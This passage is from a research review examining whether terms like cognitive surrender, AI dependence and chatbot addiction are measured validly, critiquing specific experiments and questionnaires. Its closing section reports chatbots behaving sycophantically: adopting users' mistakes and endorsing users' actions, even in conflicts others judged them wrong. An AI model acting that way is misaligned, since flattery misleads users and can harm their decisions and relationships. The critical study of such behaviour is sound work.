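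Other definitions of automation bias leave little room for this distinction. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey used "bias" in 2010 for the tendency to adopt automated advice without independent verification. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise states that automation bias discourages "active reasoning and verification". Shaw and Nave describe surrender as accepting the AI's answer as one's own "without verification". Other researchers studying overreliance use the terms "passive blind compliance" and "thoughtless reliance", which seem to describe the same behaviour. Shaw and Nave's definition may add only that people treat the answer as their own. If people who surrender come to believe that they worked out the answer themselves, that would be a separate effect that researchers could test for.

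Margondai and colleagues acknowledge that the signs of autonomy surrender correspond to known problems, including automation complacency, skill atrophy and poor performance when people suddenly have to take over from an automated system. They also claim that these effects build up over time and that there is a threshold. If so, working alone should become sharply harder after a certain amount of AI use, whereas ordinary skill decay might make it steadily harder. Until somebody finds such a jump, the older terms describe the same observations.

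The term "cognitive sovereignty" has two meanings. Klein and Klein used it in 2025 for the general goal of intellectual independence, while Konigsberg later used it for three abilities: noticing when an AI is doing one's thinking, staying connected to how one's beliefs are formed, and telling one's own conclusions from absorbed ones. Konigsberg distinguishes sovereignty, which concerns whether one is doing the thinking oneself, from metacognition, which concerns how well one is thinking.

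The evidence for this distinction is indirect. Fernandes and colleagues found that people who used ChatGPT on law-school admission problems overestimated their scores by four points on average. Konigsberg concludes that the participants could not tell their own reasoning from the AI's. But they may have known which answers came from ChatGPT and overestimated how accurate those answers were.

A more direct test would show people their finished work and ask them to identify which arguments were theirs. Memory researchers have long studied this ability as source monitoring, which is not one of the six constructs that Konigsberg compares with cognitive sovereignty. Konigsberg acknowledges that no instrument for measuring it exists yet, so nobody can calculate how cognitive sovereignty correlates with other constructs.

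### What the surrender experiments measured

Shaw and Nave ran three preregistered experiments with 1,372 people in all, using seven problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known item from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had instructed to give the correct answer on some problems and the tempting wrong one on others.

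The first experiment had 359 participants and took place in a laboratory. Those without the chatbot answered 45.8% of problems correctly. Those with it answered 71.0% correctly when it was set to give right answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. They consulted it on about half the problems, and when its answer was wrong they followed it 79.8% of the time. Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%.

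The 79.8% exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answer was the one people were already inclined to give. If the chatbot affected only the problems on which people consulted it, the fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% amounts to about 27 extra errors per 100 consultations (14.3 / .528). People gave the chatbot's wrong answer in about 80 of every 100, so in most of those cases they would probably have been wrong anyway. The experiment didn't record people's answers before they consulted the chatbot, which could have shown who changed their mind.

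In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per problem. The time limit lowered accuracy, but accuracy still depended heavily on whether the chatbot was right. In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned after each problem whether they had been right. This group rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the control group.

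Across all three experiments, Shaw and Nave classified how people responded when they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. They counted following the wrong answer as surrender (73.2% of cases), rejecting it and answering correctly as offloading (19.7%), and rejecting it but still answering incorrectly as a failed override (7.1%).

This scoring does not match their definitions. It counts people as having surrendered if they work through the chatbot's explanation and are fooled by it, but leaves out those who copy a correct answer without reading it, although this is surrender by their definition. The "offloading" category is even odder, because it consists of people who rejected the chatbot's answer and solved the problem correctly themselves. The 73.2% is the rate of agreement with wrong advice, a standard measure of overreliance.

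Individual differences do not distinguish surrender from overreliance either. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, as most theories of overreliance predict. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow them, perhaps because they scrutinized the answers more or perhaps just because they were better at spotting the mistakes.

Shaw and Nave hoped that the third experiment would help separate surrender from ordinary deference based on the chatbot's apparent accuracy, since feedback should weaken such deference. Feedback and payment together did weaken it considerably. Some people still followed wrong answers, but this doesn't show that they had stopped thinking. The feedback showed that the chatbot was often wrong, but it didn't indicate which later answers would be wrong.

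### Performance without the AI

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) measured people's performance and persistence after they lost access to AI. In the first experiment, 354 online participants received 15 fraction problems. A randomly chosen group could use GPT-5 for the first 12 and then lost it without warning. On the last three problems, the AI group solved 57% and the control group 74%. The AI group also skipped more problems (20% against 11%), which Liu and colleagues treat as a sign of reduced persistence.

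The gap in the first experiment is probably inflated, because the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and people in the AI group could meet this requirement by copying the AI's answers. Together with a simple attention check, this rule removed 43 of 163 control participants but only 6 of 191 in the AI group, so more of the weakest participants probably remained in the AI group. A second experiment with 667 people used an unaided pretest instead. The AI group solved 71% of the final problems and the control group 77%, a statistically significant difference. The difference in skipping (10% against 7%) was not significant.

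In both of the study's experiments, about half of the gap in solved problems came from participants giving up and skipping more problems, and the rest came from extra wrong answers. The study can't distinguish deskilling from missed practice, because the control group had just worked through the earlier problems alone. It also can't show whether any effect lasts, because the test was given immediately afterwards.

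How people used the AI may matter more than whether they had it. In the second experiment, participants who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who said they had asked for hints or clarification. The two groups had similar pretest scores, but participants chose how to use the AI, so differences in motivation may explain some of the gap.

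Maier and colleagues tested this idea with 704 people, also using fractions. Some received feedback on how much help they had requested and what this meant for their learning. The feedback roughly halved the odds that they would ask for complete answers and raised their odds of success on a later unaided test by about 50%. A reward for using less help had no detectable effect on either outcome. This study is the most useful for distinguishing the terms because it measured requests for answers separately from later unaided performance, and the feedback changed both. It does not establish whether people asked for answers after careful thought or without thinking.

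*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun et al., 2026) looked for similar effects outside the laboratory. It analysed 3.2 million interactions over ten years on ALEKS, an online mathematics platform, and compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with interactive graph problems, which are harder to give to one. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. The decline was 31.3% in high school and 9.0% in middle school, with no detectable change in Grade 5.

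Data from a separate placement test supported AI use as the explanation. Time spent on word problems also fell in unsupervised tests, but not in supervised ones. In unsupervised tests, the odds of answering a randomly assigned word problem correctly, again relative to graph problems, rose by 85%. In supervised tests, they fell by 25%, which would lower a 70% success rate to about 64%. The 25% estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 44%.

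Rismanchian and colleagues call their results a population-level indicator of cognitive surrender, but they did not observe how any student used AI. A student who pasted in a problem and studied the explanation until they understood it would also finish faster. The time data and the test data come from separate datasets, so they can't show that the students who saved the most time also learned the least. The findings are consistent with widespread answer offloading and weaker learning, but they don't distinguish surrender from offloading, or deskilling from a failure to learn.

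Time is also an imperfect measure of offloading. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 836 people do short tasks either alone or with AI. AI made no overall difference to how long the tasks took, but it lowered reported effort by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale. The correlation between time and reported effort was only .26. Two studies of offloading could therefore get different results because one timed people and the other asked how hard they had worked.

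To show deskilling, researchers would have to measure an ability before people start using AI and again later, preferably alongside a comparison group. They could then test how quickly people recover the skill. Margondai and colleagues point out that relearning a skill is usually much faster than learning it for the first time. A student who is good at fractions again after ten minutes of practice had probably become rusty, whereas one who needs a full course may never have learned them.

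### Gerlich's correlation of −.75

*AI Tools in Society* (Gerlich, 2025) surveyed and interviewed 666 people and reported a correlation of −.75 between cognitive offloading and critical thinking. Taken at face value, this means the two share 56% of their variance, a remarkably strong relationship between a habit and an ability. If both scores had a reliability of .85, correcting for measurement error would strengthen the correlation to −.88, which is larger in absolute size than the .84 correlation between grit and conscientiousness.

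Part of the correlation may arise because both scores come from self-report. People who want to appear thoughtful may say both that they seldom leave their thinking to AI and that they examine evidence carefully. But this effect would have to be very large to explain most of the correlation. Even if this tendency accounted for 36% of the variation in each score, pushing the two scores in opposite directions, and both scores had a reliability of .85, offloading and critical thinking themselves would still have to correlate about −.80 to produce the observed correlation.

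Overlapping items could produce a correlation of this size more easily. To use two invented items, an offloading scale might include "I ask AI for the answer instead of working it out", and a critical thinking scale might include "I work things out before I accept an answer". A person who agrees with the first will almost have to disagree with the second. Scales built from items like these would correlate negatively because they measure the same habit in opposite directions.

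Researchers could check whether the scales overlap by asking people to sort the items without knowing which scale each came from, then recalculating the correlation without the items they confuse. A stronger check would correlate logs of what people ask a chatbot with their scores on a reasoning test taken without the chatbot. If the correlation stayed near −.75, neither shared wording nor a shared questionnaire could explain it. If it fell to −.20, most of the original correlation probably came from how Gerlich measured the two constructs.

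Even if the correlation remained after these checks, it would not show that offloading damages critical thinking. People may offload more because they find reasoning difficult. Age may also affect both offloading and critical thinking, since younger participants in Gerlich's study used AI more and scored lower on critical thinking.

### The case for the newer terms

Liu and colleagues' experiments are the best argument for a term besides overreliance. Their chatbot had the correct solution to every problem, so nobody could overrely on it in the sense of accepting wrong advice, yet people who had used it did worse afterwards. Maier and colleagues likewise argue that correct help can harm learning in general if it replaces the work that would have taught the skill. However, "answer offloading" and "unaided performance" already describe what Liu and colleagues measured, without any claim about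 surrender.

Existing questionnaires may also miss experiences that people recognize in themselves. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) studied software engineering students who felt they had given up their judgment over what the AI was doing. Their answers to closed survey questions did not reveal this, but in open responses and focus groups they described it, along with the emotional toll and a sense of disconnection from their work. Such accounts are a good basis for new questionnaire items, but they do not show that surrender is a single construct, since loss of judgment, low mood and disconnection may have different causes.

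New names can also draw attention to a neglected problem. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences and found that only 10 of about 18,000 in 2025 concerned threats to cognition and mental health, and none concerned deskilling. But a keyword search can miss relevant work that uses different words, such as a paper on deskilling that only refers to "performance after assistance ends", and every new synonym makes this more likely.

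### How to tell surrender from overreliance

Surrender and ordinary overreliance should differ in how people respond to obvious errors. A person who reads an AI's answers but trusts them too much should still reject most of the absurd ones, while someone who has stopped evaluating the answers should accept absurd errors about as often as subtle ones.

Suppose two people, when told to check, each catch 95% of obvious errors and 50% of subtle ones. Without that instruction, the first accepts 20% of obvious errors and 90% of subtle ones, while the second accepts 90% of both. The second person can catch obvious errors but usually doesn't, which is what "surrender" ought to mean. An experiment that used only subtle errors would find that both people accept 90% of errors. Shaw and Nave's chatbot always gave the tempting wrong answer, so their experiments could not detect the difference between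 them.

The test should use tasks on which people care about being right, since accepting an answer unread can be sensible when little is at stake. It should also include correct AI answers, and participants should have to explain how the AI reached them. Those who surrendered should be unable to do so, even when they answered correctly. If people always accept fewer answers as errors become easier to see, "surrender" would explain no behaviour that "overreliance" doesn't already cover.

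## Dependence on AI and AI addiction

Research on AI dependence concerns people who can't do without AI, or who suffer when they try. A person who accepts a chatbot's answers without reading them may still be able to do without it. Researchers use the term "dependence" for at least three problems. Compulsive use means people keep using AI although they want to stop or know it is harming them. Functional dependence means they can't manage some task without it. Emotional attachment means they value a chatbot as a companion and feel its absence as a loss.

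Each problem can occur without the others, and none requires the user to accept wrong advice. A person with diabetes depends on insulin but doesn't crave it, and most people are attached to their friends without losing control of how often they see them.

### Three problems that look alike

Cases are hard to classify when one complaint fits both functional dependence and compulsive use. Suppose a consultant is still asking a chatbot for new versions of a presentation at two in the morning. She says that she can't stop, and also that she couldn't have written it alone. In *Development and validation of the AI dependence scale for Chinese undergraduates*, Wu, Ni and colleagues (2026) treat this kind of endless refinement as loss of control, but she may just need the help. One way to find out is to have a skilled colleague finish the presentation. Her problem was functional dependence if she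 then goes to bed, and compulsive use if she keeps prompting.

Functional dependence can also look like attachment. Suppose a man who has recently moved abroad asks a chatbot to explain every official letter, and he panics when the service goes down. He depends on the function if another chatbot that explains letters equally well would calm him, but he is probably attached to the old one if he still wants it back. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites users of the companion app Soulmate who described its shutdown as the loss of a relationship, some of them with grief and sleep problems, and an equally capable app might not have consoled them.

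Compulsive use and attachment are the hardest pair to separate. Suppose a student spends four hours a night in romantic role-play with a chatbot character and fails an exam. He may be attached to the character, or he may be unable to stop playing. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, found both patterns in 334 Reddit entries about addictive chatbot use, along with a third in which people ask endless questions. If the student would happily switch to a new character with a better story and play just as late, compulsion is the better description. If he would refuse to switch, attachment is at least part of the problem.

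### Where the questions come from

A good questionnaire should give these people different results. The main ones are poorly suited to this, partly because most were adapted from questionnaires about something else. *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) drew on scales for problematic use of the internet, smartphones, games and social media, and on interviews with 31 students who considered themselves highly dependent. Wu and colleagues reworded items about smartphones, so that feeling nervous without a phone became feeling anxious without AI. The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale (Yu, Chen and Yang, 2024) follows the criteria for internet gaming disorder in the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. Tiring and İslamoğlu (2026) tested a translation of this scale in *Adaptation Study of the Problematic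 ChatGPT Use Scale into Turkish*.

Two other scales depart further from the addiction model. Goh (2025), in *Generative artificial intelligence dependency*, started from research on internet and smartphone addiction to develop the scale's items. According to Alkan, Boduroğlu and Yıgıter (2026), in *Adaptation and validation of the generative AI dependency scale*, the scale omits tolerance, the need for ever larger doses, because people who use AI more as they get better at it are not necessarily addicted. Yankouskaya, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-D12*, rejected clinical criteria altogether because people may turn to a language model for efficiency or support without being ill. They wrote items from their own theory of how people come to depend on language models.

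| Scale | Source of items | Factors | Sample | Offered as convergent or related evidence | Offered as discriminant evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-D12 | Developers' own theory | Instrumental dependency; relationship dependency | 526 UK users | Item coherence; links with internet addiction, trust in the model and acceptance of AI | Its two factors compared with each other |
| Generative AI Dependency Scale | Internet and smartphone addiction research, revised for AI | Cognitive preoccupation; negative consequences; withdrawal | 1,223 people in the US and Singapore | Link with an existing AI addiction scale | Links with the Big Five personality traits |
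| AIDep-22 | Phone addiction scales, technology acceptance questionnaires and the idea of cognitive offloading | Emotional, functional and cognitive dependence; loss of control | Two samples of 400 students at one Chinese university | Item coherence; links with academic self-efficacy and reported AI use | Its four factors compared with one another |
| Conversational AI Dependence Scale | Scales for other technologies; interviews | Uncontrollability; withdrawal; mood modification; negative impact | 547 and 687 Chinese students | Item coherence; links with social media addiction, loneliness and insecure attachment | Its four factors compared with one another |
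| Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale (Turkish version) | DSM-5 criteria for internet gaming disorder | One | 301 adults in Turkey | Item coherence; correlation of .52 with an AI dependence scale | The same AI dependence scale |

"Item coherence" here means statistics such as the average variance extracted, which several of the developers report under convergent validity. These statistics compare a scale only with itself, so they are not evidence that different measures of dependence agree. Similarly, comparing a scale's own factors can show that the scale has separate parts, but not that any part differs from loneliness, anxiety or ordinary internet addiction.

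### What the validation studies found

LLM-D12 barely passed the Fornell-Larcker test, with an average variance extracted of .504 for its instrumental factor and a squared correlation of .503 between its two factors. The test is a poor guide, and the factors are probably distinct because their correlation is only about .71. But the scale has no factor for compulsive use. It puts an item about losing track of time spent with the model in the instrumental factor, so the consultant with her presentation and a programmer who only needs AI for work could get similar scores.

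Yankouskaya and colleagues also lost most of their protection against people who agree with everything. Eight of their 26 original items were reverse-worded, so that agreement meant less dependency. They dropped seven of the eight for failing a quality check. These items may have been badly written, or some participants may have agreed with both the regular and the reverse-worded items. In the final scale, agreement with 11 of the 12 items raises the score.

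AIDep-22 has the opposite problem, because its four factors correlate only .21 to .26. Wu and colleagues rightly take this as evidence that the dimensions are distinct, but they also combine them into one total for "AI dependence". If a single underlying dependence produced correlations of about .24, it would account for only about 24% of the variation in each factor. Two students with the same total could therefore have quite different problems. The cut-offs are also arbitrary. An average answer of 3.50 or more on a five-point scale counts as high dependence, whether or not the student has been harmed.

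The names of the factors can also confuse. "Emotional dependence" in AIDep-22 includes feeling tense when a difficult problem comes up and AI can't help, which is closer to functional dependence than to a bond. "Relationship dependency" in LLM-D12 includes treating the model as a genuine companion. A researcher who combined results for the two as evidence about emotional dependence on AI would commit the jingle fallacy.

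Chen and colleagues criticized earlier scales for overlooking what is distinctive about chatbots, such as people outsourcing their thinking. Their first draft had eight dimensions, including "virtual intimacy" and "cognitive outsourcing". Neither of these emerged as a separate factor in the factor analysis, and the four dimensions that remained could describe dependence on almost any technology. The scale's correlation with social media addiction is hard to interpret because Chen and colleagues measured that addiction with the Bergen scale, which was also one of the sources for their items. A very high correlation would suggest that the new scale was redundant.

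Goh compared the Generative AI Dependency Scale with the Big Five personality traits, but this is an easy test because few people would suspect that dependence on AI is really extraversion or agreeableness. Loneliness, anxiety and problematic internet use are much more plausible alternatives. Alkan and colleagues' Turkish version fits the three-factor model very well (CFI .996, RMSEA .053), but they included no other scales and so, as they acknowledge, could not test discriminant validity. Their sample of 640 also included 48 people who said they did not use AI. The statistics indicated that the scale worked the same way for these people as for users, but it is unclear how non-users could experience withdrawal from AI.

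Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) make a better comparison in *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence*. They adapted five items about craving from a scale for emotional dependence in close relationships, and gave them to Chinese adolescents along with a scale for addiction to short videos. Among 1,676 participants, the scores correlated at only .219, and a model that treated both as a single digital dependence fitted very badly (CFI .473). This is good evidence that emotional dependence on AI is not just a general inability to put down a phone. Yang and colleagues point out that the result does not show that their construct is distinct from problematic AI use or frequent AI use, which are closer to it.

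### A scale declared valid despite poor fit

A claim that a scale is valid can rest on weak evidence, as it does for the Turkish version of the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale. Tiring and İslamoğlu tested whether all 11 items reflect one factor and obtained a CFI of .819 and an RMSEA of .178, both far from the usual cut-offs. They call the fit "weak to moderate", yet conclude that the scale is valid and reliable and that the analysis confirmed its single factor.

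The correlations that Tiring and İslamoğlu publish suggest why the model fits badly. The average correlation is about .55 among the first four items and about .72 among items 5 to 10, but only .39 between the two groups. Treating the groups as two scales gives a heterotrait-monotrait ratio of about .62, well below the usual cut-off of .85 for distinct constructs. The questionnaire may therefore measure two things, a possibility they leave to future research. The whole scale still has an alpha of .91, which they count in its favour.

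They also use one AI dependence scale as evidence for two different conclusions. They interpret its correlation of .517 with the ChatGPT scale as evidence that the two measure similar things, and a heterotrait-monotrait ratio of .509 as evidence that they measure different things. A moderate correlation can fit either conclusion unless researchers say beforehand how strongly the constructs should be related. In addition, 105 of the 301 participants reported zero hours of ChatGPT use. Some may have been rounding down, but a sample with so many light users provides little information about problematic use.

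### What studies say they measure

The mismatch between scales' names and their questions extends well beyond these examples. In *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use found in a July 2025 search. They sorted the studies' concepts into three strands: behavioural addiction, cognitive overreliance, and psychological or emotional dependence. These roughly match compulsive use, functional dependence and emotional attachment, respectively. They then read the available questionnaires and judged what the items were about. The counts below come from their table and leave out studies that gave no definition.

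| Stated concept | Items about addiction | Items about cognitive reliance | Items about emotional dependence | Mixed or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural addiction | 7 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Cognitive overreliance | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Emotional dependence | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The items match the stated concept in 10 of the 29 entries and clearly belong to a different concept in 11. The other 8 are mixed or unclear. Three studies appear twice, so the 29 entries represent 26 studies. The reviewers sorted the items by judgement, and other readers might classify some differently. The mismatch is still striking for emotional dependence, where only one of six entries used items about that concept and four used items about addiction.

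One study described AI dependence in terms of behaviour, but its items included "ChatGPT is like an intimate friend" as well as difficulty in stopping. Agreeing with another item, about always preferring ChatGPT for finding information, may only mean that the person finds it useful. A study of users of Replika, a companion chatbot, took seven items from a scale for addiction to fast food. Studies that reuse a scale can also repeat a mismatch between its items and what it is meant to measure. Five studies in the review borrowed the Dependence on AI scale, whose five components include fear of becoming obsolete and the need to maintain an up-to-date image. Someone who never uses AI could have these anxieties about it. Tiring and İslamoğlu used a Turkish version of the same scale as their standard of comparison.

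Mismatches like these can produce misleading findings about causes. Suppose loneliness predicts AI dependence in one study and academic stress predicts it in another. If the first study's questionnaire covered companionship and the second's covered coursework, the results could look like two causes of one problem when they concern different problems. More than half of the studies in the review sampled university students, for whom coursework is an obvious reason to use AI.

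Dagnino and colleagues also warn against treating all reliance as a disorder. People have long relied on calculators and search engines, and handing routine work to AI may improve what they do. They see reliance as a problem when it involves impairment, loss of control or distress, which questions about frequency and preference do not measure.

### The case against "ChatGPT addiction"

*People are not becoming "AIholic"* (Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux, 2025) argues that researchers have no good grounds for calling intensive chatbot use an addiction. It notes that new technologies have repeatedly set off moral panics, especially when people adopted them quickly, so researchers' suspicion of chatbots is unsurprising. This history is a good reason for caution, but it isn't evidence about chatbots, since a predictable alarm can still be correct. The World Health Organization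 now recognizes gaming disorder, for example, although researchers still dispute it.

The critics next turn to measurement, counting at least four scales for ChatGPT addiction, all modelled on the criteria for substance use disorders. Such criteria can make ordinary behaviour look like an illness, as Satchell, Fido and colleagues (2021) showed in a satirical paper, *Development of an Offline-Friend Addiction Questionnaire*. They reworded items from social media addiction scales to refer to spending time with friends, then validated the questionnaire in the usual way with 807 people. It had three factors, and its scores were stable over four weeks (correlations of .72 to .86) and related to personality and risk-taking in plausible directions. Scoring rules common in social media research classified 69% of the sample as addicted to their friends.

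The questionnaire produced stable factors and plausible correlations even though it asked about friendship, which most people consider healthy. Such results are therefore not enough to establish an addiction, though social media addiction and AI addiction may still be real. Thinking about friends often, or feeling better after seeing them, is a normal part of friendship. The same answers about heroin would suggest addiction because of what is already known about heroin.

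*Addictive use of social media scales are not necessarily measuring problematic behavior* (Maurage, Billieux and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence about which criteria cause this problem. It reanalyses answers to a social media scale from 190,335 students in 40 countries. In most regions, two criteria separated from the rest: salience (the activity dominates a person's thoughts) and tolerance. Separating them improved the fit only slightly (CFI .981 against .978), which would be weak evidence alone, but the correlations are more informative. Salience and tolerance were almost unrelated to psychological problems, sleep problems or life satisfaction, while the other criteria were weakly related to them. If the same is true of AI, scales that include these two criteria will count some enthusiastic users as addicts.

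Scale developers accept part of this criticism. Yankouskaya and colleagues object to clinical criteria on much the same grounds, and the Generative AI Dependency Scale dropped tolerance as a criterion. Wu and colleagues kept criteria from addiction research but gave loss of control its own factor, to separate students who use AI intensively for a project from those who can't stop. This is a sensible reply, although their total score mixes the two groups again.

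Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues argue that researchers need convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, psychological distress and functional impairment before calling a behaviour addictive. Yankouskaya and colleagues can reply that LLM-D12 measures dependency, which in their view does not necessarily indicate dysfunction. That answers the criticism, but it also means that a high score alone does not show harm. For example, a user who turns to a chatbot for most decisions and makes better ones as a result would score high on the instrumental factor.

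The last premise is that existing research does not meet this standard, though scale developers have some evidence that it does. Chen and colleagues found that people with higher scores reported worse psychological outcomes and lower wellbeing, and Goh found links with procrastination, loneliness and lower task performance. But both scales include a factor for negative consequences, so some of these links may arise because the items already measure harm. It is also unclear whether dependence causes these problems or results from them. In *AI Technology Panic*, Huang, Lai and colleagues (2024) followed 3,843 adolescents and found that mental health problems predicted later AI dependence, but not the reverse.

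Shen and colleagues reply more directly to the critics. The Reddit users they studied described conflicts with the rest of their lives and relapses after they tried to quit. These accounts show that some people have these problems. They can't show how common the problems are, because Shen and colleagues searched for posts with words such as "addiction" and "hooked". They also can't establish the paper's claim that chatbot addiction is a distinct condition. Someone absorbed in an escapist role-play might have been absorbed in an online game a few years earlier, and only a comparison with gaming addiction could show whether the chatbot matters.

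The critics are right that the scales do not justify diagnosing anyone or estimating how many people are addicted. Their arguments are weaker against the narrower claim that some people use chatbots compulsively and suffer as a result.

### Questionnaires and usage logs

For digital media in general, people's reports of their use agree poorly with usage logs. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of discrepancies between logged and self-reported digital media use* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) found an average correlation of .38 between self-reported and logged use. For questionnaires on problematic use, the average correlation with logged use was only .25, so the two shared about 6% of their variation.

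The .38 correlation counts against the accuracy of self-reports, because both measures are meant to capture the same quantity. The .25 is harder to interpret, because problematic use is not the same as heavy use, and even a perfect questionnaire might correlate only weakly with hours. A programmer may have a chatbot open all day without any problem, while someone who uses one for 40 minutes a night can't give it up. Logs could provide better evidence of compulsive use if researchers looked at behaviour closer to the definition, such as how soon people return after deciding to take a week off.

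The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a four-week trial of ChatGPT that combined usage records with questionnaires, including the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale. Participants who used the chatbot for longer each day reported more loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use, and less contact with other people. But they chose how long to use it, so loneliness may have led to longer use instead of the other way round.

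The trial also randomly assigned its 981 participants to text or one of two voices, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Compared with open-ended conversations, personal ones slightly increased loneliness but tended to reduce emotional dependence. If both effects are real, the loneliness and emotional dependence questionnaires measure different things, because the same change moved their scores in opposite directions. Among heavy users, non-personal conversations were associated with greater emotional dependence, which is surprising if the scale measures a bond. Some of those participants may have come to need ChatGPT for practical tasks and reported that need on a scale about emotions.

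### Reading the conversations

A third method is to have people read users' conversations. Nguyen and colleagues analysed 114 conversations that 110 adults donated from Replika and Character.AI, another companion app, after excluding fictional role-play. Three to five annotators read each conversation and checked it for 14 behaviours related to emotional overreliance and 35 kinds of harm. The annotators agreed reasonably well on the behaviours, with a median Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement as kappa does, of .73.

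At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 72 conversations (63.2%), and at least one harm appeared in 12 (10.5%). So at least 60 of the 72 conversations with signs of overreliance contained no visible harm. Five conversations accounted for 60.7% of the messages that contained any of the behaviours.

The 63.2% figure depends heavily on what counts as a sign of overreliance. The most widespread behaviour was treating the chatbot as a genuine companion, which annotators found in 58 conversations. One user, for example, asked a chatbot about its "life as a spy". Such behaviour is hardly more than normal use on an app designed for companionship. Nguyen and colleagues state that no single behaviour establishes dependence or harm, and a headline reporting "overreliance in 63% of conversations" would omit that qualification.

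They also separate how people rely on a chatbot from what happens to them as a result, which most questionnaires don't do, but the separation is incomplete. "Emotional dependence to AI" is one of the 14 behaviours, while "dependency" and "attachment" are listed as harms. Emotional dependence occurred together with harm 25 times, and in 11 of these the harm was dependency. Those 11 cases are closer to counting one thing twice than to showing that reliance leads to harm. A stricter test would use only harms recognizable without knowing about the reliance, such as distress or a damaged relationship.

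Four of the behaviours have the same names as items in LLM-D12, so we can compare the two methods. In the questionnaire, the items most strongly related to the relationship factor are about feeling less alone (loading .94) and having less need to talk to others (.93). In the conversations, annotators marked these behaviours only 7 and 5 times out of 1,711. Sharing details of one's private life, which has a lower loading (.79), appeared 608 times. People may feel less alone without telling the chatbot, in which case transcripts won't show much of what matters about attachment. Or some people may agree with a questionnaire statement about loneliness that has little to do with how they use the chatbot.

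Compulsive use is even harder to find in transcripts, which rarely show that someone had meant to stop earlier. Annotators marked one case of compulsive return in the whole collection, and their agreement on that behaviour was the lowest of all (.53). Usage logs are better suited to detecting compulsive use, and testing people without the chatbot is better suited to measuring functional dependence.

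The people who donated their conversations had also answered a survey about their attachment to the chatbot, so researchers could check whether those who reported the strongest attachment also showed the most signs of it in their conversations. A high correlation between two such different methods would be convergent evidence, which the questionnaires lack. If the correlation were close to zero, at least one of the methods would be measuring something other than attachment.

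## Sycophancy and the belief change attributed to it

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he skipped his sister's wedding to watch a football match, and it replies that he was right to put himself first. He finds the reply honest and balanced. He becomes surer that he did nothing wrong and never apologizes, and his sister stops calling. Research on sycophancy covers four separate things in this example: what the chatbot wrote, how the man perceived it, how his beliefs changed, and whether the change did harm. Measuring one gives evidence about the others only if somebody has shown that they are linked.

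### What the model does

The simplest tests use questions that have right answers. SycEval, one such test summarized in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025), examined how three chatbots responded when a user disputed their answers to questions about mathematics and medicine. It found sycophancy in 58.19% of interactions, but this figure includes both "regressive" cases, in which the chatbot adopts a user's mistake, and "progressive" cases, in which it accepts a user's valid correction. A chatbot should accept valid corrections, so only the regressive cases fit the usual definition of sycophancy.

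The regressive cases were most common when the user cited a source for the mistake, so the chatbots may have been deferring to the user or may have been bad at judging citations. Researchers could tell which by giving a chatbot the same citation with no sign of what the user believes.

Personal advice seldom has a right answer to compare a model's response with. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier attempt by Myra Cheng and colleagues to address this problem. Cheng's team defined social sycophancy as excessively preserving the user's positive self-image, or "face", and looked for five behaviours: validating the user's feelings, endorsing the user's side in a moral conflict, hedging, avoiding direct recommendations, and accepting the user's framing of the problem. Language models scored higher than human respondents on all five.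 But some of these behaviours can be appropriate. A good therapist often validates a client's feelings without endorsing what the client did, and a chatbot that has heard one side of a quarrel has reason to hedge.

Social and factual sycophancy can conflict. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot replies that they did nothing wrong, the reply contradicts the user's stated belief, so it would not count as sycophantic on a test of factual agreement. It may still be what the user hoped to hear. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) calls sycophancy a "fragmented construct", and a model's score on one kind of test may be a poor predictor of its score on another.

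Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, use a narrower measure:

action endorsement rate = responses that explicitly affirm the user's action / (responses that explicitly affirm it + responses that explicitly do not)

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models. On general requests for advice, the models endorsed users' actions 47% more than human respondents did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The top comment on each post said the poster had behaved badly, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

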